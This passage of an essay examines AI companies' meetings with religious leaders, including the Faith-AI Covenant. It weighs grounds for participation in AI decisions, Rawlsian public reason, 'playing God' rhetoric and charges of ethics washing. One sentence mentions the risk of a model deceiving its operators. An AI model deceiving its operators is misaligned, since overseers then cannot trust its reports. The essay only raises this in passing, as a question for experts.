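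Any effect on the constitution is harder to trace. The Associated Press reports that religious and ethics leaders helped with it, and Anthropic confirms that it asked people from different traditions for comments. But the current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) came out in January, two months before the March meeting, so that meeting could affect only later versions. Green recalled that participants wondered "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

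### The Faith-AI Covenant

A second series of meetings began in New York that spring, with representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on extremism and child protection, called the series the Faith-AI Covenant. The Alliance's partner was Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later went into British politics. She hopes the companies will eventually commit to a set of principles that draws on many faiths.

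IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists eleven religious bodies. Five are Christian, including the Archdiocese of Newark and the World Council of Churches. The others are Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Baha'i. Scientific American describes Anthropic meeting a very similar mix of faiths in late April, possibly at the same event.

Participants discussed what happens when people ask chatbots for comfort or moral judgement, and what developers owe those people. They met under the Chatham House Rule. The principles remained a goal when the meeting ended, and the organisers planned six more meetings in 2026, the last in Abu Dhabi. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* points out that Shields also runs a firm that advises governments and companies on AI. It would therefore help if someone without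 clients in the industry judged whether companies were keeping the principles.

### Five grounds for a seat

People give at least five reasons why someone should take part in decisions about AI, and each reason would lead to a different group of participants.

| Ground | Whom it admits | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | AI researchers, and a few clergy with technical training | Most clergy, philosophers and politicians |
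| Being affected | Almost everyone, as individuals | Almost nobody, so no group gets a special place |
| Representing many people | Large religions with recognised leaders, trade unions, political parties | Small faiths, unaffiliated people, members who disagree with their leaders |
| A tradition of moral reasoning | Theologians, philosophers, legal scholars | Ordinary believers, and clergy who have not studied ethics |
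| Power to carry out decisions | Companies, governments, churches that run schools or hospitals | Most of the people who live with the results |

Members of scientific assessments are usually appointed for their technical expertise, which largely explains why the UN's panel of 40 has no specialist in religion. Some religious scholars have that expertise. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who studied engineering and advises the Vatican on AI, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel. But most clergy would not qualify. Cantú told Christian, in *'We all have a voice' on AI*, that he had learned everything he knew about AI in the previous five months. His view of how much risk is acceptable would still be worth considering, even if he is not the person to ask how likely a model is to deceive its operators.

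In the same interview, Cantú relied mainly on the second ground, saying that parents, teachers, children and workers have a voice because AI affects all of them. If so, a Catholic has the same claim to take part as an atheist, and a lottery is a better way to choose participants than inviting a bishop. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that this ground, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. The ground still supports inviting religious groups to discuss the uses of AI that affect them most, such as chatbots that give spiritual advice.

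Shields supports her argument by citing the billions of people who follow the world's religions. But about a quarter of the world's people have no religion, according to the Pew Research Center, and those who do often disagree with their religious leaders. In a 2024 Pew survey, 59 per cent of American Catholics thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, a position the Church rejects. There is no reason to expect closer agreement on AI, which most believers have never heard their leaders discuss. A bishop would therefore need a survey or an assembly to report what Catholics think, rather than what the Church teaches.

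The fourth ground is the best one for religious scholars. Jewish law has an unusually relevant example. The Talmud tells of a rabbi who made an artificial man, and of another who spoke to it, got no answer and turned it back to dust. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being, a golem, could count as one of the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not. He reasoned that the second rabbi had not committed murder by destroying it, and would not have destroyed it if it had been of use for prayer. People who worry about what they owe to a chatbot can learn from his reasoning even if they do not accept the authority of the Talmud.

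A long tradition can also preserve mistakes. Christian and Muslim scholars defended slavery for centuries, although religious arguments later helped to end it. Experience in moral reasoning is therefore a good reason to hear from these scholars, but other participants still have to judge their arguments. The same standard would include secular philosophers and exclude a religious leader who had a large following but no training in ethics.

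The last ground for giving a group a seat is practical, because people who have to carry out a decision may ignore it if they took no part in it. Churches have power over their own schools, hospitals and investments, and a bishop could decide next month how Catholic schools in his diocese use AI. But churches have almost no power over the release of a new model, while the companies have nearly all of it. Giving seats only on this ground would leave most decisions with the people who already make them, which the pope objects to.

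Cantú adds that the Church has nothing to gain from AI financially or politically, so people can trust its motives. The Church probably has less at stake than the companies. But the task force's stated aims include protecting religious liberty, and any church has an interest in whether people take moral advice from a priest or a chatbot.

### Religious reasons in public decisions

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether religious arguments should count when a government makes law. The American philosopher John Rawls set out the best-known restriction in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that people in a free country will always disagree about religion and the good life, yet the law applies to all of them. He concluded that citizens owe each other "public reasons" on constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, meaning reasons that others could reasonably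 accept whatever their own beliefs. In 1997 he relaxed this restriction, allowing people to argue from their religion at any time as long as they also gave sufficient public reasons in due course.

Suppose a bishop wants to ban chatbots designed to make children emotionally dependent on them. He may tell legislators that God made every child in his image. Rawls would also want him to give a reason that an atheist could accept, for example that children cannot protect themselves from manipulation. If he had no such reason, Rawls would say he should not support the ban, at least if it concerned basic justice.

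The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought this asked too much of individual believers. In a 2005 essay, he argued that people could use purely religious terms in newspapers, meetings and churches, but that parliaments, courts and ministries had to base their decisions on reasons that did not depend on faith. Somebody therefore had to translate religious arguments into secular terms. Habermas thought secular citizens should share this work and be open to learning from it. He believed the idea that humans are made in the image of God had already entered secular thought as the equal dignity of all people.

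The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff replied to Rawls that the restriction asks many believers to go against their conscience, because they think they have a duty to base their views about justice on their faith rather than find separate reasons. Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, sees no good reason to single out religion, since a law based on Kant's philosophy would be just as unfair to people who reject Kant. Rawls largely agreed, as he applied his rule to secular philosophies of life as well. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects that Habermas is unfair to secular citizens because his approach discourages them from arguing in public on the basis that religious claims are false, even if they sincerely think so.

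Religious arguments about AI can also be hard to translate into secular terms. A theologian may hold that no machine can have a person's moral status because only human beings have souls. The nearest secular claim is probably that no good evidence shows machines can suffer, but new evidence could overturn that claim without affecting the theologian's. A legislator who relied on the secular claim would therefore be replacing the theologian's argument, and might later have to change a law that the theologian would want to keep.

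None of this justifies excluding religious people from the deliberation. Rawls and Habermas limited the reasons that can justify a law, but not who may testify about it. Congress can hear the bishops and then decide on grounds that other people share, and a citizens' assembly can let members explain their views in any terms they like.

It is harder to say how Rawls's rule applies to companies. The rule did not cover private associations, and on that view Anthropic may consult anyone it likes. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, including about abortion and dying, and a developer's decision about how a chatbot should answer can affect more people than many laws do. It therefore seems fair to expect developers to give public reasons for those decisions, even when the idea came from a conversation with a theologian.

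### Traditions that do not add up

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. This only works if moral views can be averaged. For example, a patient may ask a chatbot whether to stop treatment that keeps him alive. One tradition may tell him to accept death and another to preserve life as long as possible, and advice to stop half the treatment would satisfy neither.

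Business Standard reports a deeper objection from Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, that companies tend to think of a religion as a set of moral rules they can extract. This view fits Judaism, Christianity and Islam better than traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the study of religion, adds that European scholars defined Hinduism and Buddhism as separate "world religions" fairly recently. A company that invites one representative of each world religion may think it has represented all of humanity when it has only followed a Western list. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI will mix the traditions together until none of them makes sense.

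Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who attended the New York meeting, also said that religious communities have different priorities. Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any one worldview. It is looking for what religious traditions teach about how character forms, which is easier to agree on than abortion. But methods of forming character usually aim at a particular idea of a good person. Monasteries and military academies, for example, both teach discipline, but for different purposes.

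Disagreement among religious scholars is a stronger reason not to average their views than not to invite them. If developers or officials need to know where people differ and why, they should record each view separately. A covenant that every faith can sign will probably be as general as the Rome Call. A report that explained why Catholic, Buddhist and secular scholars disagreed about artificial companions, for example, would be more useful to someone writing a rule.

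### "Playing God" and godlike machines

Religious language may also confuse the discussion, as the phrase "playing God" did in the debate on genetics. In the AI debate, technologists often introduce such language themselves. According to The Independent's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geoffrey Hinton said of the technology that "it really is godlike". In The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is reported as saying that when people talk about building one true AI, it is almost as if they think they are creating God.

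Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, worries that such language makes people tribal and harder to reason with, and helps leaders inspire obedience. Her warning is fair when applied to executives who present themselves as prophets, but it applies less to theologians, who have their own reasons to reject the comparison. *Antiqua et Nova* warns against treating something people have made as a substitute for God, which it calls idolatry. A secular reader can take this as sound advice not to trust a system merely because it seems to know everything.

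The phrase "playing God" still doesn't help much with particular decisions. Someone who says that developers are playing God might mean that they understand their systems too poorly, that they have too much power, or that nobody should try to make a mind. Better testing would address the first complaint and regulation might address the second, but only stopping would address the third. Anyone who uses the phrase in a hearing will probably be asked which of these they mean.

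### Public relations and distraction

Some critics think the companies are mainly after a better reputation. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, sees "some aspect of PR" in the meetings. He also thinks that companies are belatedly recognising a moral obligation and that some of their staff are asking honest questions. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?* quotes Green recalling that some Christians at the March meeting first wondered whether Anthropic wanted political allies. Green left convinced that the staff were sincere.

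Green and other Catholic scholars filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to a news report quoted by Currier (2026). The company was in court because the Pentagon had blacklisted it after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The scholars may simply have agreed with Anthropic, since the Vatican had opposed autonomous weapons for years, but their support means that Green is not a neutral source on the company's motives.

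Véliz suggests judging companies by what they do and the incentives their business creates, rather than trying to work out whether they are sincere. By that standard, the meetings have achieved little that outsiders can see, apart from one experiment. The companies could easily improve on this by publishing the advice they receive and what they did about each point, much as the President's Commission wanted federal agencies to do.

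Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was an American science envoy for AI, calls the talks "at best" a distraction and at worst a diversion from what really matters. She thinks companies expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered there were none, and are now trying religion to handle the grey areas. Her criticism applies most to Shields's version of the project. Shields says regulation "can't keep up" and proposes that companies meanwhile follow principles worked out with faith leaders. If legislators believed such principles were enough, they would have less reason to act.

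Talks between companies and religious leaders need not replace regulation, and may even add to the political pressure for it. The Catholic bishops talked to companies and lobbied Congress for regulation on the same day, and some of what they learned from the experts may have made them better lobbyists. The pope also wants regulation.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes a more basic objection, that discussions of how to make AI good assume companies will build it, when people should first ask whether they want it built. This seems true of the company meetings, since Anthropic asked its guests how to form Claude's character, not whether to train a more powerful Claude. Evans described a similar shift in the genetics debate, from arguing about ends to arguing about means. But religious leaders need not keep to the questions a company invites them to discuss,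 and the clergy who signed the germline resolution in 1983 asked Congress for a ban. A theologian who attends can raise Baker's question both in the meeting and in public.

### Do secular ethicists do any better?

Most of these objections apply to secular ethicists as well. They disagree about the basics of their subject. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, roughly a third favoured each of three main approaches, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties, or by the character they express. Secular ethicists also represent nobody, since the public did not choose them. An argument that depends on accepting one of these approaches would fail Rawls's test, just as an argument from scripture would.

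Companies and governments can also use secular ethicists for show. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics. Employees protested against one of its members, and Google dissolved the council within about ten days of announcing it. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger served that year on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. He complained afterwards that only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and that the group had dropped the list of forbidden uses he had worked on. He called the result "ethics washing", and critics now make the same charge against Anthropic's meetings.

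Secular ethicists have an advantage in addressing a religiously mixed public because they usually argue from premises that do not require faith. Many theologians can also argue this way, and those who advise governments are used to doing so.

Religious leaders have the advantage that AI companies do not pay their salaries. A company can stop inviting a bishop who criticises it, but it cannot dismiss him. By contrast, Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her.
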